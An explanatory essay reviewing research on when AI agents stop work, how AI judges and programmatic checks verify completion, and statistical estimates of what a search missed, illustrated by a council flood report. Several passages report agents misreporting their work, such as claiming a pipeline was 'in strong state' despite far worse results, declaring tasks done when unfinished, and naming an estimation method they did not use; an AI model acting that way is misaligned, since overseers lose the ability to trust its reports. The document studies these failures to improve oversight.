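Context anxiety resembles the behaviour of the small models that answered on their last action, because in both cases a limit determined when the agent stopped, whatever state the work was in. The small models knew the limit and used all of it, while Sonnet 4.5 relied on its own estimate of the limit and stopped too early. An operator who sees an agent finish early on long jobs can test for this by splitting the same job into smaller parts and starting each with an empty context window. If the agent then does more on each part,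 it was probably stopping early because of the window's size.

### Teaching a model to recognise enough

Instead of working around the model, a developer can try to train the decision into it. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, did this with pairs of nearly identical cases, one with enough information and one without. Their main example was medical diagnosis:

1. GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, played both doctor and patient in conversations about 1,233 diagnosis problems.
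2. After each question and answer, a separate model tried to name the illness from the conversation so far, which gave a success rate for every point at which the doctor might have stopped.
3. The researchers looked for an answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 per cent, and labelled the conversation up to that point "stop".
4. They replaced the last question and answer with another that left the success rate below 30 per cent, and labelled the altered conversation "continue".
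5. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained a small model on the conversations, labels and explanations.

The two conversations in a pair have the same length and differ in one exchange, so the model can't get both right by learning to stop once a conversation is long enough. A model with ordinary training did learn to stop that way. In three conversations that the researchers plotted, it became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. The untrained model was unlikely to stop at any point. With paired training, the chance of stopping jumped when the patient gave the decisive answer.

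On 100 new diagnosis problems, the trained model stopped at the right point more often than the others and led to more correct diagnoses than asking a fixed number of questions. On 200 skin conditions, which its training had not covered, its lead was smaller, while the untrained model and the one with ordinary training did worse than asking a fixed number of questions. The researchers also applied the method to mathematics, where the model had to decide when to stop reasoning. On problems from a 2025 competition, it got more answers right with less text.

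Results were more mixed when the researchers directly tested whether models could recognise when to stop. They used 102 conversations, some with enough information and some with the crucial exchange altered. The untrained model was right 57 per cent of the time. Training on pairs without the explanations raised this to 85 per cent, but training with the explanations raised it only to 66 per cent. The researchers argue that explanations help the model apply what it has learned to new cases, citing a simple classifier that did better when given the internal state of the model trained with explanations. That comparison used only about 30 conversations, and its margins of error overlap.

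The method needs a success rate at every possible stopping point, so it needs problems with known answers. A council writing a flood report has no such rate for week four. CaRT also learns from sudden jumps in the success rate, and in the medical work the researchers excluded conversations without a jump from their measure of good stopping. A report tends to improve gradually instead. The trained model only decided when to stop, while a different model chose the questions, so the study doesn't show whether an agent can learn to both search and stop well.

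The officer could still use the idea to test the agent. She might take a report that the council accepted, make a copy without the landowners' answers, and ask the agent whether the research in each version is complete. If it approves both, she knows not to rely on its judgement of whether research is complete.

Zhang and colleagues list later methods, from 2026, that train agents when to search and when to answer, check that the evidence suffices, add a separate controller, or prevent agents from stopping when the evidence doesn't support it. They didn't test any of these, but they did test Search-R1, an earlier agent that had learned to search by reinforcement learning. After five useless judgements in a row, it answered on 18 per cent of questions.

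### One agent, both mistakes

The same agent can also stop too early on some questions and too late on others of the same kind. When its search tool failed throughout, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27 per cent of questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B answered 34 per cent of the time after one or two bad results in a row, when the tool might well have recovered, but only 2 per cent of the time after four or five.

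A single setting can also change an agent's mistake from failing to answer to answering too soon. Qwen3-32B has a reasoning mode, in which it writes out a long chain of thought before each reply. When a tool failed throughout, the model answered 11 per cent of questions with this mode off and 97 per cent with it on. When the tool would have recovered after two bad results, the model answered before seeing a real result on 2 per cent of questions with the mode off and 47 per cent with it on.

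It is therefore a mistake to describe a model as one that stops early or one that goes on too long. A simpler account fits much of the evidence, though none of these studies tests it. An agent tends to stop when it has something that looks like an acceptable answer, and to continue when it doesn't. A plausible page to edit, or an answer that comes up during a long chain of thought, is enough to end the search. An agent that finds only irrelevant paragraphs has nothing to hand in, so it keeps searching. The account also explains why instructions matter, since permission to answer from memory makes more answers acceptable. It doesn't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 went through run after run without offering answers it could give when the harness forced it to.

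If the account is roughly right, both mistakes can occur in one report, and the first can cause the second. In a hypothetical case, the officer gives an agent 40 actions for a report in five parts. The county's online archive of drainage records returns the wrong files, and the agent spends 25 actions on it. With 15 left for the other four parts, it takes the first cost estimate it finds for the wall and never looks into the sewers, though the finished report is as long as usual.

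Enforcing the five-result rule as Zhang and colleagues did would end the whole run at the archive, which is worse. They also tried a version with two search tools, which suits the officer better. The second tool always worked, but the prompt described it as slower and more expensive. When the first tool was broken, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the second by its fourth action on only 17 per cent of questions. Its success rate when the first tool was broken rose from 5 to 22 per cent once the harness disabled that tool after five useless results and left the second available. Qwen3-32B switched almost every time without help and gained nothing from the rule.

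Applying this to the archive would leave the agent 35 actions for everything else. The archive might only have been down for the afternoon, so the harness should also record that it cut off the search, and the agent should list the drainage records as missing. The officer can then try the archive again on Monday.

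## Checking a claim that the work is finished

When an agent lists the drainage records as missing, the officer learns about that gap but not about any the agent overlooked, and she can't find those by asking it whether the report is complete. She needs a completion check, in which a person or program that did not do the work tests the claim that the report is complete.

### Why the worker is a poor judge

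An Anthropic engineer found that agents asked to evaluate their own work usually praised it confidently, even when it was obviously mediocre to a person. The tendency was strongest in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. The officer's report has the same problem.

In an extreme case from *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks for testing agents, an agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method averaged about 17, against 3,395 for the method it was supposed to improve. The agent had changed some code or started a job but hadn't compared its results with anything.

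*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between estimated and actual success. Three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent running on the same model then read each solution, without seeing the test results, and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that worked |
|---|---|---|
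| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers also overestimated solutions by other companies' models, so a preference for one's own work can't fully explain the error. Seeing a solution may even have made the estimates less useful. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before any work had started, although the differences were within the margin of error. On one task, an agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success in advance and named the setting it was most likely to get wrong. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the solution failed. The officer could write down in week one what is most likely to go wrong with the report, and check that first in week six.

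Where a model reviews its work also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate software fixes from 0 to 10. In a new conversation, a fix that worked outscored one that didn't in 99 per cent of comparisons. When models rated a fix in the same reply in which they had written it, the figure fell to 89 per cent. Simply telling a model that it had written the fix made little difference. To have a model review a draft, the officer should therefore paste it into a new conversation rather than type "are you sure?" at the end of the old one.

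Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The share of failed solutions that got an estimate of 70 per cent or more fell from 72 to 45 per cent, and the cost of each review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it was no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, though the sample was too small to be sure of this.

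### Judges that find the fault and approve it anyway

Anthropic's engineer used a separate judge because it was much easier to make a judge sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. But in early runs, the judge still approved work after finding real faults and dismissing them as minor. It also tested mostly the obvious features, so it missed bugs that appeared only in unusual use.

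The engineer tuned the judge by reading its logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions to prevent them. For the earlier web page designs, the engineer had also given the judge graded examples with a breakdown of each score, which brought its scores closer to the engineer's own and made them drift less. The minimum score for each criterion presumably helped too. Even after tuning, the judge missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

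This kind of tuning puts one person's judgement into written instructions, so it needs plenty of verdicts to compare and a person who can recognise good work. A council with a single flood report doesn't have enough verdicts. The officer can still give a judge the altered report she used to test her agent, an old one with the landowners' answers removed. She should look at the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a faulty document for the wrong reason. If the judge rejects the altered report because the summary is too long, it has failed her test.

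She should also ask the judge to give its reasons before its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes judges that had to give a number first and then produced reasons to fit it. It also finds that judges give too much credit for tidy presentation. In one example, a judge gave a piece of code 4 out of 5 and a person gave it 2.

#### How lenient judges are

The largest measurement, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,019 recorded runs of agents doing web, phone and desktop tasks. Three people labelled each run a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Twenty-seven models then judged the same runs. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong refusals three to one, and every model's most common error was accepting an unfinished task. The best judge was right 89.7 per cent of the time, but only 69.7 per cent on 284 hard cases, mostly ones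 on which the human labellers had disagreed. A judge that always answered "failed" would have done as well on those cases.

The judges relied mainly on the agent's own account of what it had done. When Sun and colleagues showed them a different selection of screenshots, accuracy changed by less than half a point. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by about 7 points and 23 per cent of verdicts changed. A judge that depends on this text can accept a failed run because it ends with a confident claim of success. But hiding all of the text would not solve the problem, because the drop in accuracy shows that some of it is useful.

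Adding judges helped little, because they tended to be wrong about the same runs. A majority vote of the three best scored about one point higher than the best judge alone. Longer reasoning improved the weaker judges by a few points but barely helped the strongest.

A judge's verdict can also depend on what else is in its conversation. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected a database and both confirmed that an agent had transferred all 200 rows. But one judge had also received a false note from an earlier "expert" screening, and it marked the run as a failure.

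In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three models to look for errors in mathematical solutions that people had confirmed were correct. The models reported errors 3 to 12 percentage points less often when the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of a different problem than when it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. They had become less ready to report an error, but the researchers found no sign that they had become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The change may have been an improvement here, because most of the false alarms the researchers examined by hand were plain mistakes. But if a council uses one judge through several rounds of correction, a draft might pass in the fourth round partly because the judge has become less strict. Using a new judge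 for the last round would avoid this.

#### When a judge is worth its cost

Suppose again that three of the council's ten reports are unfinished, and that an extra week of work costs £1,000 per report and prevents a £3,000 mistake on each unfinished one. Suppose also that a judge catches 70 per cent of unfinished reports and wrongly rejects 30 per cent of finished ones, which is about how the best judge did on Sun and colleagues' hard cases. On average, using the judge saves the council £4,200 on the three unfinished reports, after paying for the extra weeks, and wastes £2,100 on the seven finished ones. The council gains as long as it pays less than £2,100 for all ten verdicts.

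If only one report in ten is unfinished, the same judge saves £1,400 and wastes £2,700, so the council would be better off without it even if it were free. A judge's value depends on how often the worker fails as well as on the judge's accuracy.

Anthropic's engineer similarly found in practice that the judge is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to the limit of what the model could do alone, and the judge caught important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could build many of the same things unaided, and for those the judge only added expense. It still helped with harder parts. In a run that took about four hours and cost $124, agents built a music production program. The judge found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It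 was less help with the music itself, because the model can't hear.

### Tying each answer to a record

Some checks require no judgment. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host city of three annual conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. The agent claimed to be done after filling in 8 of the 21 cities. An automatic check of the required cells rejected that claim and accepted a later one only after all 21 were filled. But counting filled cells doesn't show whether the cities are correct.

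Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, goes further with a method called evidence-carrying termination, which also tests whether the agent's records support each answer. It has four parts:

1. Before the run, the operator lists the answers that the result must contain. For each one, the list sets the permitted calculation, the place and period the evidence must cover, and the rounding error allowed.
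2. As the agent works, the harness logs every tool call, including what came back and whether the call succeeded.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each answer, it gives the value, the log entries behind it and the calculation that connects them.
4. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks every entry and repeats every calculation. If anything fails, the run continues and the agent gets the reasons.

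Suppose the agent reports that the basin costs £3.6 million, and cites a building estimate of £2.4 million, a land valuation of £700,000 and an upkeep estimate of £500,000. The program adds these figures up and gets the same total. It would refuse the certificate if the valuation were for a field on the other side of the river, if the upkeep lookup had returned an error message, or if the agent had left out the price of the culverts.

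Liu first tested the method on 288 snapshots of runs, each with a planted fault such as a missing answer or an altered figure. It approved none, while the approval rules of an existing agent system approved 252. But the planted faults mostly broke rules that the method was built to enforce, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. Liu acknowledges that the design favours the method. The test is more useful for showing what each rule contributes. The method approved all 36 snapshots with a missing answer when the rule about missing answers was removed, and all 36 with an altered value when recalculation was removed.

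A second test used live runs on 24 new tasks. The main comparison covers 22 of them, each started three times from a point where the work was complete and three times from a point where it was not.

| What decided whether to stop | Unfinished runs ended too early (of 66) | Finished runs wrongly refused (of 66) | Runs completed with support (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
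| Language model that read the whole record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The language model was strict but imprecise. It accepted fewer than half as many unfinished runs as the controller, but it rejected almost a third of the finished ones, so it had the fewest supported completions.

Evidence-carrying termination took on average about one more decision, 4,653 more tokens, 2.3 more seconds and a quarter of a US cent more per run than the controller. It refused none of the 66 finished runs, so the total of 97 implies that only 31 of the 66 unfinished runs reached a supported answer. The check kept the other 35 from claiming success, but they did not reach a supported answer within a budget of four decisions and three further tool calls.

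The results come from a single author, who tested one set of models on made-up tasks such as looking up or adding figures in a generated database. No outside group has reported reproducing them. The prices and house counts in a flood report resemble these tasks, but most other parts, such as the explanation of why the basin is better than the wall, do not.

Requirements in practice are also less rigid than in Liu's tasks, because there is often more than one good way to meet them. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) sets out the acceptable kinds of evidence for each conclusion before the agent starts. A separate program rejects conclusions that the recorded results don't justify and directs the agent to other checks that might still succeed. On 480 tasks using public records, an agent that was shown only the requirements reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7 per cent, while the system reported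 none. The council could accept either a signed letter from a landowner or the officer's note of a phone call that the landowner has confirmed by email.

### Reopening a run from outside

A reviewer can use a log to check that the officer's figures have support, but not to establish that she should have looked at another scheme. Once an agent's run is over, its instructions can't make it look further.

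In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) therefore have a program outside the agent make the decision. The program starts the agent and waits for it to finish evaluating a candidate or to stop. It then sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, a separate call to a language model. Depending on the judge's reply, the program leaves the agent alone, corrects it or reopens the run. Even after the agent writes its final report, the run continues until the program records the run as finished.

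The agent had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in different regions of the world. It had to find a single global formula, based on inputs such as dryness and rainfall, with no special rules for particular places. When it had detailed instructions but not the outside program, it tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. Adding a paragraph that urged it to borrow mechanisms from other fields changed its starting point, but it still stopped just as early.

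The outside program made one run that looked finished try combinations it had skipped. It blocked another run from ending because the chosen formula's improvement over the baseline was too small to distinguish from noise. The first run still kept the baseline in the end. The extra search gave more reason to believe that nothing better was easy to find, but Srinivasan and Paragiri don't report the resources it used, so a reader can't tell whether it was worth doing.

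#### The best score and the boreal forests

The same study shows how a good overall score can hide a serious fault. The ecosystem model predicted too much fire in regions that seldom burn, so an obvious fix was to lower its predictions there. A formula that does this can also lower predictions for cold northern (boreal) forests, which do burn.

The agent produced a stronger and a gentler version of such a formula. The stronger one scored higher overall, 0.6774 against 0.6767, a difference small enough to be noise. In the boreal regions, the stronger version lowered the score by 0.086 and the gentler one by 0.004. The overall score averages all regions, so improvements elsewhere hid this drop. The judge rejected the stronger version because of the regional figures, and the gentler one was accepted.

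The judge and the agent used the same model, GPT-5.5, so the judge had no advantage in ability. However, the judge had no part in producing the formulas and had to look at the regions one by one. The reversal rests on one clean run, and the study doesn't estimate how often an outside judge changes the outcome.

The officer could make the same mistake with two designs for the basin. For example, one might protect 226 houses but flood 12 in a lane that has always been dry, a net gain of 214, while the other protects 210 and floods none. If her report gives only the net totals, the council will prefer the first design without knowing about the lane. Checking the effect on each street would reveal the flooding.

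### Catching a conclusion before the report depends on it

By the time an agent claims to be finished, its early conclusions have already influenced what it searched for and wrote. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a check when the agent adopts a conclusion. The system, which works on top of the publicly available research agent Open Deep Research, keeps a map of the sources, the competing explanations, and the plans and draft passages that depend on each conclusion.

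Before the agent commits to a conclusion, a language model predicts how doing so would change the map. The system averages three quantities, each between 0 and 1: how far the conclusion would rule out other explanations, what share of the evidence contradicts it, and how much work the agent would have to redo if it turned out to be wrong. The risk is this average multiplied by the chance that later research would *not* expose a mistake. The system blocks the conclusion if the risk is above 0.35.

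For example, suppose the agent is about to conclude that all the town's flooding comes from the river, and the three quantities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.5. If its remaining plan has only a 20 per cent chance of exposing a mistake, the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the agent has to leave the question open. If the plan already includes the sewer records and the chance of exposing a mistake is 50 per cent, the risk is 0.25 and the agent can go ahead. If strong contrary evidence turns up later, the system withdraws the conclusion and marks the passages that depended on it as out of date, but keeps findings that have other support.

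Abaskohi and colleagues tested the system with four models on two sets of 100 research tasks, each with a list of findings that a good report should contain. On average, the system raised the share of listed findings that reports included by 3.6 percentage points, and the share of the reports' own findings that matched the list by 3.1 points. The best result on either set was only 40 per cent of the listed findings, so a report could pass every check along the way and leave out most of what it should contain.

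They also counted premature commitments, which are conclusions the agent accepted but later evidence in the same run overturned. With GPT-4o as the agent, these fell from 31.7 to 13.1 per cent of accepted conclusions in the ordinary setting. The headline reduction of 59.1 per cent matches the average over this setting and two others, in which the agent began with a stronger or weaker explanation. Only the GPT-4o results include this measure.

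Blocking accounted for most of the gain. When the system predicted the risk but let every conclusion through, the rate was 30.9 per cent, about the same as with no system. When it withdrew conclusions after contrary evidence appeared but blocked none, the rate was 31.2 per cent. Blocking without withdrawal brought it down to 14.5 per cent. As with the rule that took search tools away from agents after five useless results, the prediction helped only when the system acted on it. The full system added 14 per cent to the running time and about 6 per cent to the text the models had to read.

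Under this measure, a conclusion counts as premature only if the agent later finds evidence against it, so an agent that stops looking after its first conclusion would have a perfect record. The researchers did not test whether the predicted risks were accurate.

### What a check on the flood report can establish

Together, these methods cover much of what a council would want to know about a report. They can confirm that every required part is present and that a record supports each figure, and they can list the alternatives the officer tried and why she rejected them. A check of the council's five illustrative minimums might work as follows.

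| Minimum | What a check can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Three schemes of different kinds | The report compares a wall, culverts and a basin | Whether a better fourth scheme exists |
| A price with land and upkeep | Each amount has a source, and the total is right | Whether ten years of upkeep is long enough |
| Houses protected in the same storm | All three counts use the same storm | Whether it is the right storm to plan for |
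| An answer from every landowner | There are twelve answers, and the names match the land register | Whether the owners will still agree next year |
| A clear summary | Two councillors named the risks it gives | Whether those are the main risks |

Most of the open questions are about the standard used to check the work. If the requirements don't say how many years of upkeep to include, a program will accept a total based on either ten years or thirty. *VReAct* (2026) notes that a fixed rule gives consistent verdicts but passes any work whose errors it doesn't cover. Liu's guarantee likewise assumes that the list of required answers is adequate and the log is accurate.

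A person or language model acting as judge can more easily notice something outside the list, but is also more likely to be lenient. The council can use a program to check the sums and sources, and have a judge check the rest in a new conversation with instructions to find faults. Neither will reliably catch a mistake in what the council asked for.

The list of rejected alternatives can also be padded. If the council requires three, the officer can add two weak ones and reject each in a sentence, so someone has to read her reasons.

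The council also needs someone to check the standard separately from the report. Ideally, that person will live with the result and will check the standard before the work starts. A householder whose cellar floods from the drains can read the five minimums and ask which of them covers her cellar, without reading 60 pages on river walls.

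## Estimating what a search has missed

The council can check that the flood report compares a wall, culverts and a basin, but that check can't show whether a better fourth scheme exists. The council can estimate how many options the officer overlooked, without repeating her work, by asking somebody else to look as well and comparing the two lists.

### Comparing two lists

Suppose the officer's long list has 24 options for reducing flood damage, from river walls to raised wiring. A colleague who hasn't seen it writes a list of 20, and 15 options appear on both. He found 15 of her 24, or 62.5 per cent. If he found the same share of all the options there are, his 20 make up 62.5 per cent of the total, which is therefore 20 ÷ 0.625 = 32. Starting from her side gives the same answer, since she found 15 of his 20, or 75 per cent, and 24 ÷ 0.75 = 32. In general, the estimate is the product of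 the two lists divided by the overlap:

24 × 20 / 15 = 32

The lists contain 24 + 20 − 15 = 29 different options between them, so about 3 are on neither.

Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen's estimate of fish in a Danish fjord in 1896 and Lincoln's of waterfowl in 1930. The colleague doesn't have to search as long as the officer did. If he lists eight options in an hour and she already has four of them, she has probably found about half of what exists, although with so few options the true share could be between a sixth and five-sixths.

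The simple formula fails at the extremes, estimating that nothing is missing when the two lists are identical and that the number of options is infinite when they have none in common. Chapman's correction, from 1951, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 25 × 21 / 16 − 1 = 31.8 options in total, or 2.8 missing, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The usual 95 per cent interval for the total is about 27 to 36. Since the two lists already hold 29 options, the interval for missing options is 0 to 7.

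Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's estimate is often too low and that it fits searchers who stop at a number fixed in advance. For two people who each look for everything, Webster and Kemp add one to the number of options only she found and one to the number only he found, multiply the results, and divide by the number both found. That gives an estimate of 10 × 6 / 15 = 4 missing options, with a standard deviation of 3.2. For these two lists, their probability formula gives a 7 per cent chance that nothing is missing and a 96 per cent chance that no more than ten options are. The council should therefore take "about three" to mean between none and ten.

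The result also depends on what counts as the same option. If the officer decides that two of the matched pairs are different schemes, the overlap falls to 13 and the simple estimate of missing options doubles to about 6. She should settle such cases before she calculates the estimate.

### Searchers who look in the same places

The formula assumes that all options are equally easy to find, and that an option found by one searcher is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Webster and Kemp warn that it fails worst when some options are much harder to find than the rest. Both searchers then miss most of the hard ones, see a large overlap in what they did find, and conclude that they have found nearly everything.

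Two runs of the same AI model are an extreme case, because options that come easily to the model in one run also come easily in the next. Suppose 40 options exist. In any run, the model has an 80 per cent chance of producing each of 25 of them and never produces the other 15. On average, a run finds 20 options and two runs share 16. The table compares the second run with two people who also find 20 each.

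| Second searcher | Shared with the first run | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | 16 | 25 | 1 | 16 |
| A person who finds 15 of the model's 25 and 5 of the others | 12 | 33 | 5 | 12 |
| A person equally likely to find any option | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The two runs make a search that missed 16 options look almost complete. More runs don't help because they converge on the same 25 options. A person who shares only some of the model's habits gives a better estimate, but it is still too low.

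Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Agent Screening*. If one searcher finding an item makes another no less likely to find it, the overlap between their finds gives a minimum for the number of missing items and can never show that a search is complete. Searchers who specialise can break that condition. If an engineer lists 24 options and an ecologist lists 20, and they share only 5 because each kept to their own field, the formula gives a total of 96, which may be far too many.

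With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the dependence, but they have to choose how. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two analyses of the same medical literature search, which estimated 82 and 127 missing articles.

### How alike different models are

Using models from different companies may only partly avoid the problem. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 openly available models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers to each prompt were, where 1 means identical in meaning. The average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for two from different models, and 0.657 for two from different people. Using different models therefore closed about half of the gap between repeating one model and asking different people.

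Such scores are hard to interpret because much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in a similar style. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models and treated them as a sign that the models converge. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of answers to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Very similar pairs were still two to three times as common in the earlier data as among these pairs, so some excess similarity remained. The 2026 paper also found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so an officer could ask each run to start from a different place.

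One of Schaeffer and colleagues' objections was that the earlier work had no human baseline. Davey and colleagues provide one, but it has only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were about four times as long. Neither study counts how many items two lists share.

The lists in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Žatuchin, 2026) are closer to the officer's. Žatuchin asked six AI systems 50 shopping questions, such as which customer-records software suits a small business, 15 times each. On the median question, the six together named 38.5 organisations, 15 of them named by only one system. The most productive system found 83 per cent of the combined list. Within each system, ten runs found about 93 to 95 per cent of what fifteen did. Adding another system therefore seems to find more names than running the same one five more times, although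 Žatuchin found that these percentages vary with the software used to extract names from the answers.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On a larger leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 per cent), although at least one model had the right answer on 98 per cent of questions.

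If the officer's two agents both list a government flood grant that doesn't exist, the grant counts as overlap and makes the search look more thorough than it was. If each invents a different grant, a smaller share of the items overlaps, and she will look for options that don't exist. She should check that each item is real before comparing the lists.

### Items that turn up only once

When several searches or interviews each produce a list, the items that appear on only one list help estimate what all the lists missed. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) calls these items "near misses" because they could easily have been missed too.

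Suppose the officer interviews ten householders about what causes flooding where they live. Their answers are illustrative.

| Cause | Householders who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| River over its bank | 9 |
| Blocked culvert | 6 |
| Water running off the fields | 4 |
| Sewers backing up | 2 |
| Rising groundwater | 2 |
| Broken flap valve | 1 |
| Overgrown ditch | 1 |
| Road drains full of leaves | 1 |
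| A neighbour's raised patio | 1 |

She has nine causes, four of which were each mentioned by only one householder. If she had skipped one interview at random, she would have lost 4/10 = 0.4 causes on average, so the tenth interview added about that many, and she can expect slightly fewer from an eleventh. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the general form of this argument while breaking German codes. They estimated the chance that the next mention will be of a new cause by dividing the number of causes mentioned once by the total number of mentions, which here gives 4/27, or about 15 per cent.

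The statistician Anne Chao's formula uses the number of causes mentioned once, *f*₁, and the number mentioned twice, *f*₂, to estimate how many were never mentioned. If every rare cause has the same small chance of being mentioned, the numbers mentioned zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : *r* : *r*²/2, where *r* is the average number of mentions per cause. The number never mentioned is then *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), which is 16/4 = 4 here, for a total of 13. If people mention some causes more often than others, as they surely do, the true number tends to be higher, so the formula gives a minimum. For small counts, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a corrected version, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)), which gives 12/6 = 2. The officer can conclude that she has probably missed at least two to four causes and that ten interviews weren't enough.

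The estimate can make a search look complete when it isn't. Žatuchin found that the typical list from the search-enabled system in his study already matched the formula's estimate of the total, although 32 of the system's 50 lists still contained names seen only once. Twelve of those 32 had one such name and none seen twice, in which case the formula gives an estimate of zero missing items.

In *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web--Knowledge--Web Pipeline* (2026), a program searching the web for suppliers found 664 organisations, 587 of them only once. The formula put its coverage at 16.4 per cent, but the program had found only 9.7 per cent of a list of 195 known suppliers. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since many of the 664 organisations weren't on that list, but the formula gives a minimum for the total, so it is expected to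 overstate coverage.

An AI agent can also claim to have used an estimation method that it did not use. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to use capture–recapture to estimate how many valuable documents a set of sources held. The agent named the method but only scaled up a small sample, and it estimated that one source held a hundred documents. Chao's formula gave about 1,498 for that source, because 336 of the 391 documents sampled had appeared only once. An overseer should ask for the counts behind any such estimate.

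### Saturation in interviews

Researchers who do interviews often stop when further interviews bring up nothing new, a point they call saturation. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), Guest, Bunce and Johnson examined sixty interviews with women in two West African countries. They found that saturation came within the first twelve, and that the basic elements of the main themes were present after six. Twelve has since become a common target in other studies.

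Twelve interviews isn't a safe target for the officer. The women in that study were fairly similar and answered similar questions, while her householders live on different streets with different drains. If one householder in twenty knows about the sewers, twelve random interviews have a 54 per cent chance of missing all of them. A run of interviews with no new causes is also weak evidence that the search is complete. Even if each interview still adds 0.4 new causes on average, she has about a 30 per cent chance of three in a row that add none.

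Braun and Clarke have made a more basic objection, that themes are a researcher's interpretations, so the interviews don't contain a fixed set to finish finding. This matters more for a study of what flooding means to people than for a list of physical causes, because a broken valve is there whether or not anyone interprets it, and the officer can count causes.

### When to stop reading documents

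The best-tested methods come from systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find every study on a question and may have to sort thousands of records. Software can rank the records by likely relevance and improve the ranking as people read, so most of the relevant ones come early. The readers want to stop before the end, but they don't know how many relevant records are left. They aim for high recall, meaning that they have found a large share of all the relevant records.

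Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, give a test for this. Suppose the officer has 2,000 archive documents and has found 95 relevant ones by reading the 600 that the software ranked highest. She wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of stopping before she has found 95 per cent of the relevant documents.

1. She works out how many relevant documents would have to remain for her to have missed the target. With 5 remaining, she has 95 of 100 and has just reached it, so the answer is 6.
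2. She reads documents drawn at random from the other 1,400.
3. After each one, she calculates the chance of finding so few relevant documents if 6 were still among the 1,400 when she began drawing. If she finds another relevant one, she recalculates the 6 as well.
4. She stops when that chance falls below 5 per cent.

If none of the random documents is relevant, she can stop after 550 of them. She will then have read 1,150 documents and left 850 unread.

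A common shortcut is to stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. If 6 relevant documents remained among the 1,400, a random run of 50 would contain none of them about 80 per cent of the time. If 20 remained, which would put her recall at 83 per cent, a run of 50 would still miss them all almost half the time.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated several rules on 21 finished reviews, 100 times each, with a target recall of 95 per cent.

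| Rule | Reading saved | Simulations that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample and test | 15% on average | 3.3% |
| The same test on records already read in ranked order | 17% on average | 1% |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row | 41% on average | 39% |
| Estimate the total from a first sample, then read until that share is found | Usually none | 40% |

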